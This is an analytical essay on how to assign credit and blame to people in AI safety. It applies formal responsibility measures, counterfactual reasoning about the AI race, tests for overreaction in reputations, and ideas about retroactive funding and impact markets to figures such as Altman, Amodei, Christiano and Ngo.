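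Chockler and Halpern illustrate how they treat latecomers with two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it. Billy's would have broken it otherwise, but his degree of responsibility is 0 because it didn't. Suzy's is 1 if the analyst may consider a case in which Billy throws and misses, and 1/2 if that case is too unrealistic because Billy never misses. So even a formal measure depends on someone's judgment of which alternatives were realistic, and most arguments about the history of AI are about that judgment.

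### What the founder had reason to expect

None of these figures takes account of what the person knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a separate *degree of blame*, which is the responsibility a person could expect to bear, given their beliefs before acting:

blame = Σ P(situation) × responsibility in that situation

"Responsibility and Blame: A Structural-Model Approach" illustrates the difference between the two with a firing squad of ten excellent marksmen. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which. After the prisoner dies, the man with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the other nine have 0. But as far as each man knew, he had a one-in-ten chance of firing the fatal shot, so all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

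A founder can make the same calculation before opening a lab. The probabilities here are invented:

- There is a 50 per cent chance that no race follows, in which case the founder's responsibility for one is 0.
- There is a 20 per cent chance that the lab starts a race nobody else would have started, which gives a responsibility of 1.
- There is a 30 per cent chance that two other new labs would each have been enough to start the race as well, which gives a responsibility of 1/3.

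The founder's blame is 0.5 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.3. It stays at 0.3 whatever happens next, while the founder's responsibility may turn out to be 0, 1/3 or 1. A critic who condemns the founder only if a race follows is letting moral luck affect the verdict. Credit for a good outcome can be calculated the same way.

The degree of blame depends heavily on which beliefs are used to calculate it. Chockler and Halpern imagine a doctor whose patient dies because a drug is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. If the doctor had never heard of the danger, the degree of blame is 0. If the danger was well documented, a lawyer can argue that the doctor should have known of it and checked, and the degree of blame is high if the calculation uses those beliefs. It also rises if the calculation uses what the doctor believes after the death, since the death makes the drug look more dangerous.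 Legal theories have used each of these three sets of beliefs.

The second set of beliefs seems the fairest for judging people in AI safety. Beliefs formed afterwards include hindsight, and a person's actual beliefs may be too convenient. For example, a founder who becomes convinced that nine other labs are about to start the same race cuts their own blame for it to a tenth. Open Philanthropy did not discuss acceleration when it announced its grant to OpenAI, so on its stated reasoning it would bear almost no blame for any acceleration that followed. But Scott Alexander had published his warning about a careless race more than a year earlier, and a critic can reasonably say that the foundation should have given it some weight.

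Chockler and Halpern don't claim to measure moral blame. President Truman was partly to blame for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki under their definitions, but they say that judging whether he acted wrongly also requires considering what else he could have done and what would have happened if he had. Intentions matter too, and their formula leaves them out.

### "Someone else would have done it"

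People accused of accelerating AI most often answer that somebody else would have done the same thing. One critic, commenting on *What just happened?*, wrote that the only way to conclude that speeding everything up makes AI safer is through "a kind of accounting fraud", in which people treat their harmful effects as bound to happen anyway but assume the good ones would not have happened without them.

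A person's share of the credit for a benefit can differ from their share of the blame for a harm. If a careless researcher would otherwise have taken the same job, the harm would have happened anyway and only the safety work is extra. But credit and blame should both be judged against the same replacement. If somebody else would soon have developed RLHF, as Christiano believes, he escapes most of the blame for ChatGPT but also loses most of the credit for better-behaved models.

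Another commenter called the charge of fraud ungenerous and argued that even a lab with no interest in a commercial race would have to keep up with the best models to have any effect on safety. That may be true, but it only explains why the lab accepts the harm of acceleration, which should still be counted when judging the lab's effect.

The excuse that someone else would have done it anyway is weaker when that someone else is relying on the same excuse, as Ngo says happened with ChatGPT. People who worried about AI safety were deeply involved at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, the three labs that had such a chatbot in 2022. Each group could say, perhaps correctly, that stopping alone would change little. But if all three had stopped, they might have delayed the AI boom considerably. Ngo calls the result "a colossal coordination failure".

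Anthropic held its chatbot back that year and the boom came anyway, as the excuse predicts when only one of the three stops. One commenter thinks the delay mainly changed who benefited. If Anthropic had released first, the public might have adopted Claude instead of ChatGPT, and politicians might have taken Anthropic more seriously.

Ngo wants people to decide as though they were choosing for many others too, because others may copy them or reason the same way. He thinks underestimating one's influence is a worse mistake than overestimating it. He compares people who join a race because they expect to do a little good to investors who buy into a bubble because they expect to sell in time. Both are betting on what other people will do, and by joining they add to the race or the bubble.

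Ngo's rule doesn't settle much by itself, because someone who follows it still has to work out what would happen if the whole group abstained. One commenter noticed that somebody had used much the same rule to argue for joining the labs, because if everyone who worries about AI stays out, only people who don't worry will build it. Another thinks ordinary reasoning about one's own effects works well enough, because people's decisions are less closely linked than Ngo supposes.

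*Did the alignment community underestimate its power* suggests a more practical idea, pledges that take effect only when enough people have signed. Such pledges suit overdetermination well because nobody has to make a sacrifice until enough others have agreed for it to affect the outcome.

Sometimes, though, the replacement was real and owed little to the safety community. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* cites the research group Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities. In July 2024, Meta's freely downloadable Llama 3.1 was one point behind Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Chinese company DeepSeek shook the industry the following January, and in July 2025 xAI's Grok 4 matched OpenAI's o3. So a lab that released a slightly better model in those years could reasonably argue that others were about to do the same.

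The case is much weaker for 2020 or 2022. Meta, DeepSeek and xAI came close only after seeing ChatGPT succeed. Their progress strongly suggests that others could follow quickly, but it is weak evidence that any of them would have gone first.

### Whether OpenAI's path was inevitable

Karen Hao thinks OpenAI's leaders were wrong to treat AGI as inevitable. *What just happened?* reproduces a passage from *Empire of AI* in which Amodei tells her that nobody knows what AGI will look like, so OpenAI looked for systems that posed some of the same difficulties and practised on those. Hao replies that this makes sense only if AGI is inevitable. She writes that "everything OpenAI did was the opposite of inevitable", and thinks that what followed required its billionaire backers, its peculiar ideology, and Altman's drive, contacts and talent for raising money.

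Ngo answers that Moore's law would have let other labs build such models too. That objection addresses whether the models would have existed at all, which is partly a different outcome from the one Hao describes: their enormous cost and the worldwide race to enlarge them.

OpenAI used about 10,000 chips for GPT-3. If Moore's law halves the price of computing every two years, a lab that could afford only 50 chips would need between seven and eight halvings, or about 15 years, before the same budget could pay for the same project. Better algorithms would shorten the wait. Google could have paid at once, but by Hao's account it chose not to until after ChatGPT.

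This suggests that the timing of such models depended more on willingness to spend than on the price of chips. Ngo is probably right that somebody would have built them eventually. Hao has the better case on timing and on the scale of the race, but she overstates it, since other rich companies could have changed their minds for other reasons. A founder accused of starting the race in the 2020s needs to show that it would have started that decade anyway, which Moore's law doesn't establish.

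### Whether the time mattered

Estimates of the total acceleration are guesses. One commenter on *What just happened?* put the safety community's combined effect at no more than 24 to 48 months, arguing that unrelated organisations were already scaling up AI by 2012. Christiano guessed that his own work at OpenAI brought powerful AI forward by a few days. Both guesses could be right. If 100 people each brought powerful AI forward by four days, their separate effects add up to 400 days, or about 13 months. Removing all 100 at once could cause a much longer delay, because none of them would be left to cover for the others.

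A delay is useful only if people use the extra time. One participant asked what they would have done with it, and another argued that without the labs' early work, only MIRI "and a handful of friends" would have been thinking about alignment in the meantime.

The harm done by speeding up AI depends largely on why the alignment field grows. Suppose someone brings every later AI model forward by a year. If the number of alignment researchers grows over time regardless of AI progress, the world loses the last year before the most dangerous systems arrive, when the most people would have been working on the problem. If researchers join because AI has become impressive, they also arrive a year sooner, and the world loses only one of the early years, when few people were working on it. ChatGPT got the attention of governments and the public, so the second account is at least partly right. But some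 research takes years however many people join, and there is a year less for it in either case.

Christiano's overhang argument, that an earlier start makes the final stage slower, also depends on timing. A critic in the same thread pointed out that chip spending now seems likely to grow fastest at about the time AI takes over AI research. If so, the people who sped AI up to avoid a sudden later burst chose almost the worst moment, though the critic thought it was too early to be sure.

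Ngo doubts that anyone can reliably evaluate such counterfactuals. He wants the community to treat appeals to them as rationalisation by default, unless the person has shown unusual integrity, for instance by being willing to criticise a boss's harmful research plans. A participant who had debated this with him agreed that rationalisation is probably common, but thought such a strict norm would rule out too many good plans. The participant preferred that people keep reasoning about consequences as well as they can.

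Ngo's norm would also constrain critics, since "she accelerated the race" is a claim about what would have happened otherwise, just as "someone else would have done it" is. He mostly follows the norm himself, because his main charge is that alignment researchers did the opposite of what they set out to do, which anyone can check against what they wrote and built.

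## What unstable reputations imply for credit given today

Disputes about what would have happened otherwise may never end, but people still praise and blame one another. Anyone who does so in December 2026 has to decide how much to allow for a later reversal, and a simple model helps.

Suppose an observer scores a person's net effect on the world, with positive numbers for good and negative numbers for harm, and today's best estimate is m. New evidence will move this estimate over the next ten years. Assume that the movement follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of s, which is roughly how far the estimate tends to move. The chance that the estimate changes sign is then

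P(reversal) = Φ(−|m|/s)

where Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If m is 1 and s is 2, the chance is 31 per cent. If m is 2 and s is 1, it is only 2 per cent.

Many people in AI safety have a small m and a large s, because their net effect is the difference between a large benefit and a large harm. Suppose a lab founder has done 10 units of good through safety research and 9 units of harm by accelerating AI development, and new evidence will typically move each estimate by 1.5, independently of the other. Then m is 1, s is √(1.5² + 1.5²), or about 2.1, and the chance of a reversal is 32 per cent. A donor who did 10 units of good with malaria nets and hardly any harm would have almost no chance of a reversal, even if the estimate of the benefit were just as uncertain.

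An estimate with a low s can still be inaccurate. The s may be low only because nobody will learn much more about the person, as with most of the researchers who turned down jobs at the labs.

### Possible and predictable reversals

A 31 per cent chance of reversal should make the observer less sure that the person has done any good, but it is no reason to lower the estimate itself. Later evidence is as likely to raise the estimate as to lower it, so the average of the estimates the observer might later hold is still 1. An observer who cuts the estimate to 0.5 to be safe must expect later evidence to raise it by 0.5 on average, and so might as well return it to 1 now.

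A predictable reversal, by contrast, means the observer is not using information they already have. Suppose the observer scores a new founder at 1 but, having watched earlier labs, expects the score to fall by 1.5 on average. The score should already reflect that expected fall, which makes it −0.5 today.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made this argument about fear of AI in 2023. He had noticed that many people, himself included, became much more worried each time a better model came out, although anyone could have predicted such releases. He thought that people should worry in advance about the systems they expected to see.

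He also sets a limit on how likely people should think a large change of mind is. They should see at most a 50 per cent chance that their probability for something will later double, and at most a 10 per cent chance that it will rise tenfold. Otherwise, their average future probability would be higher than their present one. Someone who is 80 per cent confident that Anthropic has done more good than harm gives 20 per cent to the opposite, and should see at most a one-in-four chance of that 20 per cent ever reaching 80.

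It can still be reasonable to expect a small change in a particular direction. Suppose someone thinks Anthropic has a 90 per cent chance of building superintelligence, and a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it if it does. They now put the risk at 9 per cent. Their estimate will probably rise to 10 per cent when the system arrives, then fall to zero if all goes well. They can therefore expect to become slightly more worried at first, but not to go from 9 per cent to 50.

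### A test for overreaction

A person whose opinion swings back and forth may be overreacting to news. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, the economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019) offer a way to check this without knowing what the right opinion was. They compare *movement*, the sum of the squared changes in the probability p that someone assigns to a statement being true, with *uncertainty*, defined as p(1 − p). Uncertainty is highest when p is 0.5 and zero when p is 0 or 1.

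A rational judge here means someone who starts with accurate odds and updates them correctly. For such a judge, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. If p changes to q in one step, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

A rational judge's next opinion is on average the same as the current one, so p − q averages zero, and so does the whole expression.

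Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two tosses of a fair coin. Before the first toss, the probability of two heads is 25 per cent, so uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the probability drops to zero, and the movement is 1/16. If it is heads, the probability rises to 50 per cent and then goes to either 100 per cent or zero, and the movement is 5/16. The average movement is 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty.

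Someone's confidence that Sam Altman has been good for AI safety might go from 0.8 to 0.2, back to 0.8 and down to 0.2 again. The movement is 3 × 0.6², or 1.08, against a starting uncertainty of 0.16. A rational judge's movement is never negative and averages at most 0.16, so it would reach 1.08 no more than 15 per cent of the time (0.16/1.08).

Carlsmith's limit is stricter for this zigzag. Each swing takes one of the two answers from 20 to 80 per cent, which should happen at most one time in four, so three swings in a row should happen at most one time in 64.

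A single fall from 0.8 to 0.2 is much less suspicious, since a rational judge's confidence could fall that far up to a quarter of the time. Most of the reversals in AI safety are single swings, which are not by themselves evidence of overreaction. If the safety community had been 80 per cent confident in each of 20 people and later learned the truth about all of them, it should have turned against about four.

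Other evidence also suggests that people overreact. Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to the probabilities that more than 3,000 forecasters gave for nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The probabilities moved 20 per cent more than they should have. But prices on Betfair, a large betting exchange, moved almost exactly as much as they should have, once the economists had removed high-frequency changes that looked like trading noise.

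*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. If people judge reputations in the same way, they make too much of a missing signature on an open letter and too little of Altman's signature on the exit documents. *Base-Rate Neglect* (Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin, 2019) shows that when people give too little weight to what they already believed, their beliefs mostly reflect the latest news and may never settle.

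An opinion that never changes is not necessarily better than one that does. Confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already thinks, makes opinions change too little. But a single steady opinion cannot fail the test, because a rational judge may have heard nothing surprising. Someone who has steadily admired Anthropic since 2021 may have judged it well or ignored the news.

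### Why reputations are hard to test

The test requires probabilities, but people mostly publish their verdicts in words. It also requires a statement whose meaning stays the same. If a critic's idea of "good for AI safety" changes between two posts, the two opinions are about different questions, and the difference between them is not movement in the economists' sense. Whether Altman was good for AI safety may never be settled, so his reputation may have no final true value for opinions to approach.

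The test also doesn't work on estimates of an amount, such as m, unless the judge says how large the amount could be. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of estimates can be likely for some rational judge. An estimate that swings between 0.01 and 0.99 is strange if the answer must be 0 or 1, but may be normal if the answer could be anywhere from −1,000 to 1,000. People who think an AI lab might save or destroy humanity are also considering a wide range of outcomes, so their estimates of its founder's net effect can change a great deal without being irrational.

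One person's opinions prove little even when the test applies. If each rational person has a one-in-64 chance of making the zigzag, as many as ten out of 640 rational people following the news about Altman could make it, and a critic could then quote those ten as examples of hysteria. Augenblick and Rabin suggest using their main statistical test only when total movement across the data is at least 3. At a starting confidence of 0.8, that would take about 19 independent cases, each followed until the answer was known. Nineteen people's opinions of Altman would not be enough, because they all react to the same events.

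None of this is a reason to cling to an old opinion. Carlsmith says it is better just to say "oops" if last year's estimate now looks badly wrong.

People write about Altman and Amodei because opinion of them has changed, so the well-known cases can't show how common reversals are. A list of such cases would look the same whether 5 per cent of reputations in the field had reversed or 60. To find the rate, someone would have to choose the people first, for instance everyone who signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and record opinions of them for ten years.

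Such a study would also show which way opinion tends to move. If most founders who won early praise later lost it, observers would have good reason to give the next founder less credit from the start. Without such a study, observers have only a few vivid stories and can't work out how much less credit to give.

Successes can be just as misleading. Manifund, a platform that lets chosen individuals give away other people's money, argues in *Regranting in 2026* that because giving is "hits-based", a few successes can prove the value of its programme. One example is a $143,000 grant in August 2023 from Evan Hubinger and three others, which started the research group Timaeus. Timaeus later merged with Resolution and won $160 million from Coefficient Giving. This shows that Hubinger and the others spotted a group that a much larger funder would later support, but to show that the programme did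 more good than harm, Manifund would also have to count the grants that went badly. Richard Ngo might not count this grant as a success, because he told Resolution that he was concerned about attempts to automate alignment research.

### Records made at the time

Judges are less prone to outcome bias when they start from what a person wrote before the outcome. *We're building grantmaking.ai* describes a public platform where people can review AI safety grant proposals and build a visible record of their reasoning. A funder could then reward a reviewer for an argument that was good when they made it, even if the project failed. The main risk is that reviewers who write well will look wiser than they are, so the funder should still check their forecasts against results.

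In *What just happened?*, Ngo proposes a more demanding practice. He wants people who make complicated decisions to publish their *cruxes*, the beliefs that would change the decision if they turned out to be false. They should later either admit that events have disproved a crux or say publicly that they have changed it. He prefers individuals to do this in their own names, because group statements tend to leave nobody accountable.

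Tallinn's strategy shows how this might have worked. When he invested in Anthropic, he could have written that he would consider the strategy a failure if the labs he had funded refused to support a slowdown. In the spring of 2023, when those labs declined to sign the letter calling for a pause, readers could have applied that test themselves rather than relying on his willingness to say the strategy had failed.

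The value of a published commitment depends on what happens when someone breaks it. Anthropic announced that it was dropping its promise to pause and gave reasons, which is roughly what Ngo asks individuals to do. The announcement showed that the company had changed its mind, but it did not restore the promise. People who publish cruxes can also choose tests that they are unlikely to fail.

Ngo gives Christiano some credit for publishing a retrospective on RLHF, though he found it defensive. He complains that almost none of the field's other most influential figures, including Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, have done as much.

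He wants individuals to decide for themselves whom to work for, fund and associate with, based partly on how honestly people discuss their past decisions. He does not want a tribunal, because he thinks the field has no institution reliable enough to run one.

### Paying for results afterwards

Another approach is to wait. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has argued that it is easier to agree on what was useful than on what will be useful. *Retroactive funding* therefore pays for projects after they have succeeded. Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Markets* describes a version that also provides money upfront. Someone with an idea for ending malaria in Senegal sells shares in the project to investors. If it works, a charitable foundation buys the shares and the investors make a profit.

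In *Retroactive Funding*, Owocki (2026) calls this the most widely adopted new way of funding public goods, such as free software that anyone can use. The blockchain network Optimism has distributed more than 60 million of its OP tokens this way. Owocki also lists unsolved problems: established projects have an advantage, evaluations vary in quality, and people need money before the reward arrives.

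Many recipients in an early round were surprised by their rewards, according to Optimism's *RetroPGF2*, so the prospect of payment could not yet have influenced what people did. Optimism's *Lessons learned from two years of Retroactive Public Goods Funding* acknowledges that the network struggled in 2023 and 2024 to measure whether the programme was working.

This would be harder to try in AI safety. Buterin's principle assumes that people agree more once they have seen the result, but nine years after Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, they still disagree about whether the grant helped. Waiting longer might not settle the question. Hinton won his Nobel Prize decades after much of the research it honoured. By then physicists could be sure the work was important, but nobody could yet say whether it had been good for humanity, and Hinton himself had doubts.

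*Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects*, a 2022 post on the effective altruism movement's forum, also explains a more basic flaw in retroactive funding. Investors make money if a project does good, but their payment cannot fall below zero, so they do no worse from a project that causes terrible harm than from one that does nothing.

A commenter on the post imagines a project with a 50 per cent chance of saving one life and a 50 per cent chance of killing two people. Nobody should start it, because on average it results in a net loss of half a life. But if a foundation will pay $1 million for each life saved, shares in the project are worth $500,000 on average, and investors will fund it if it costs less than that. Sceptics can't correct the price by betting against the shares, because $500,000 already matches the expected payout.

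The reward grows with the risk. Suppose a foundation pays an amount equal to a project's net effect if that is positive, and nothing otherwise. If the effect follows a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s, the average payment is

mΦ(m/s) + sφ(m/s)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. A project certain to do 1 unit of good earns 1. A project that does 1 unit of *harm* on average earns 0.40 if s is 2, and 1.15 if s is 4. The harmful project with the widest range of outcomes therefore pays better than the one that reliably does good.

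Ordinary grants have a milder form of this problem, since a risky project needs only one enthusiastic funder. The post argues that a market makes it much worse because investors can also profit from luck. The possible harms it lists from such projects include shorter AI timelines and more intense competition between labs.

The usual proposal is to pay for the value a project turned out to have or the value a sensible person would have expected at the start, whichever is lower. Denis Drescher, who was trying to set up such a market, worked out a version called "attributed impact", and *Being an individual alignment grantmaker* mentions it as one of five partial solutions. This rule would remove the reward for a reckless gamble that happened to succeed, but it is hard to enforce because hindsight bias makes the original odds look better after a success. Careful funders can't protect the market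 either, because investors still have a reason to back reckless gambles if they expect even one careless funder to buy later.

Drescher and his colleagues replied that anyone with money can already reward whatever they like, and that prize contests have long existed. They also pointed out a real advantage, which is that a funder who expects one project in ten to succeed could evaluate a tenth as many. They still took the criticism seriously enough to cancel plans for another contest the following month and set up a group to work on the risks.

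### Making harm count

The obvious fix is to allow negative credit. One commenter on the 2022 post suggested that people who want retroactive funding should put down a deposit, which the funder could destroy if the project did more harm than good. Others proposed fines proportional to the harm, or reducing what someone earns from a good project if they also took part in a bad one.

A deposit has to be large enough to deter recklessness, but a large one also discourages worthwhile risks and keeps out people without money. Setting its size requires judging at the start how dangerous the project is, which retroactive funding was supposed to avoid. Another commenter therefore preferred compulsory insurance. Insurers would estimate the danger in advance and pay for the actual harm, as judged later by a trusted panel. This would give insurers a financial reason to look for dangers early, but people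 would have to buy the insurance before they started, when few expect to apply for a reward.

Neither arrangement would work for human extinction, the harm that people in AI safety fear most. No founder could put down a deposit equal to the value of human civilisation, and nobody would be left to collect it. Fines and insurance could at best deter smaller harms, such as those caused by releasing a model that helps criminals.

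Reputation has an advantage over a prize because it can already become negative. But it works unevenly, since a founder can lose the safety community's respect and still keep the money. Dario Amodei, for example, kept his shares regardless of what the signatories of the MisAnthropic statement thought of him.

Restraint creates the opposite problem. Under a scheme that never pays less than zero, someone who abandons a dangerous project gets nothing, the same as if they had caused a disaster. A funder could reward people for stopping, but this would attract people who invent dangerous projects in order to abandon them. It would help if researchers deposited dated, sealed descriptions of ideas they had decided not to publish, which could be opened once somebody else had published the same idea. The descriptions would prove that the researchers had thought of the idea and kept quiet, but not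 whether they could have made it work or why they held back.

### People who have to decide now

All these remedies take time, but funders, employers and voters often have to judge people by a deadline. Lightcone Commons, a funding platform announced in July 2026, planned to distribute about $20 million in its first round and hoped to run a larger one every three months. It recruits "thinkers with strong track records" to recommend grants and pays them 2 per cent of what they recommend, so someone has to decide this year whose track record is strong.

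Withholding judgment also has a political effect, because a lab's leaders keep their jobs, money and computing power while everyone agrees that it is too early to judge them. *Fighting scope and frame control from the frontier labs*, a LessWrong post from September 2026, argues that leniency towards the labs' research and public statements is a mistake when AI is advancing so quickly and the labs have such bad incentives. If Ngo is right that fear and charity protected Altman for years, the people who withheld judgment were helping him.

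This is a strong objection to saying nothing, but it does not require anyone to pretend to be certain. A funder can act on today's best estimate and use the chance of a reversal to decide how easy the decision should be to undo. Supporting the person with an m of 1 and an s of 2 is worth 1 on average. If the funder could see the new evidence before most of the effects had happened, and stop whenever the estimate turned negative, the average would rise to 1.40. For someone with an m of 2 and an s of 1, the option to stop would add less than 1 per cent. Paying in instalments or appointing someone for a fixed term is therefore most useful when the person's reputation is likely to change.

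Some kinds of power are very hard to take back, as OpenAI's directors found when they dismissed Altman. Anyone giving a person that kind of power needs to be surer of their judgment of that person than someone making a one-year grant. They can also reasonably refuse on weaker evidence than they would need to condemn the person, because nobody is entitled to run an AI lab. This is close to Ngo's view that people who pessimize should not have great power.

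Judging character quickly can also harm people. Ngo writes in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* that Resolution offered him a job, then withdrew the offer because of "vague concerns" about him. He took this as a bad sign about how the organisation would handle conflicts over power. Resolution may see the matter differently. But Ngo asks people to decide whom to associate with partly by their own sense of who is sincere, and an employer who does that will sometimes reject someone on a vague feeling. A critic who publishes a specific charge, as Ngo did with Christiano, at least gives the other person something to respond to.

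Christiano's standard in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* is to judge developers by what outsiders can verify. This suits decisions that have to be made now because it does not require guessing anyone's motives. But outsiders need enough access to check, and developers still control most of that access.

### Credit that is likely to last

Credit for accurate prediction should last longest. Once everyone can see whether a forecast came true, no uncertainty remains, so a rational judge has no reason to change their mind about it. But whoever gives the credit has to say which forecast it is for. Ngo recalls Jan Leike arguing at DeepMind in 2019 that AGI was about six years away, when almost nobody there except Shane Legg agreed. Ngo calls the view that Leike shared with Amodei "directionally correct", because AI improved faster than nearly everyone expected, but also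 "literally wrong", because they thought AGI would have arrived by now.

Some forecasts that look settled are not. Ngo considers Christiano vindicated for arguing, against Yudkowsky, that AI would improve fairly gradually. It has so far, but Christiano now fears that progress could become extremely fast once AI takes over AI research. If it does, people may decide that Yudkowsky was less wrong than he looked.

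Credit for honesty is a little less secure. It rests on statements that people can check against documents and other people's memories, and it doesn't depend on how the race to build AI ends. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign away his right to criticise OpenAI was brave even if all his predictions about AI fail. But documents can surface years later, as they did for Altman, and one proven lie does more damage than another true statement can repair. Praising someone for a specific honest act, especially one that required a sacrifice, is therefore safer than calling them an honest person.

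Credit for a person's net effect on the world is the least likely to last, because that effect depends on everything they did, what others would have done in their place, and events that have not happened yet. We can reasonably say today that Amodei was right in 2020 about what larger models could do, and that he took a real risk when he refused the Pentagon. Both statements will probably hold whatever happens to Anthropic. Anyone who says he has made the world safer, or more dangerous, should add how confident they are and what would change their mind.
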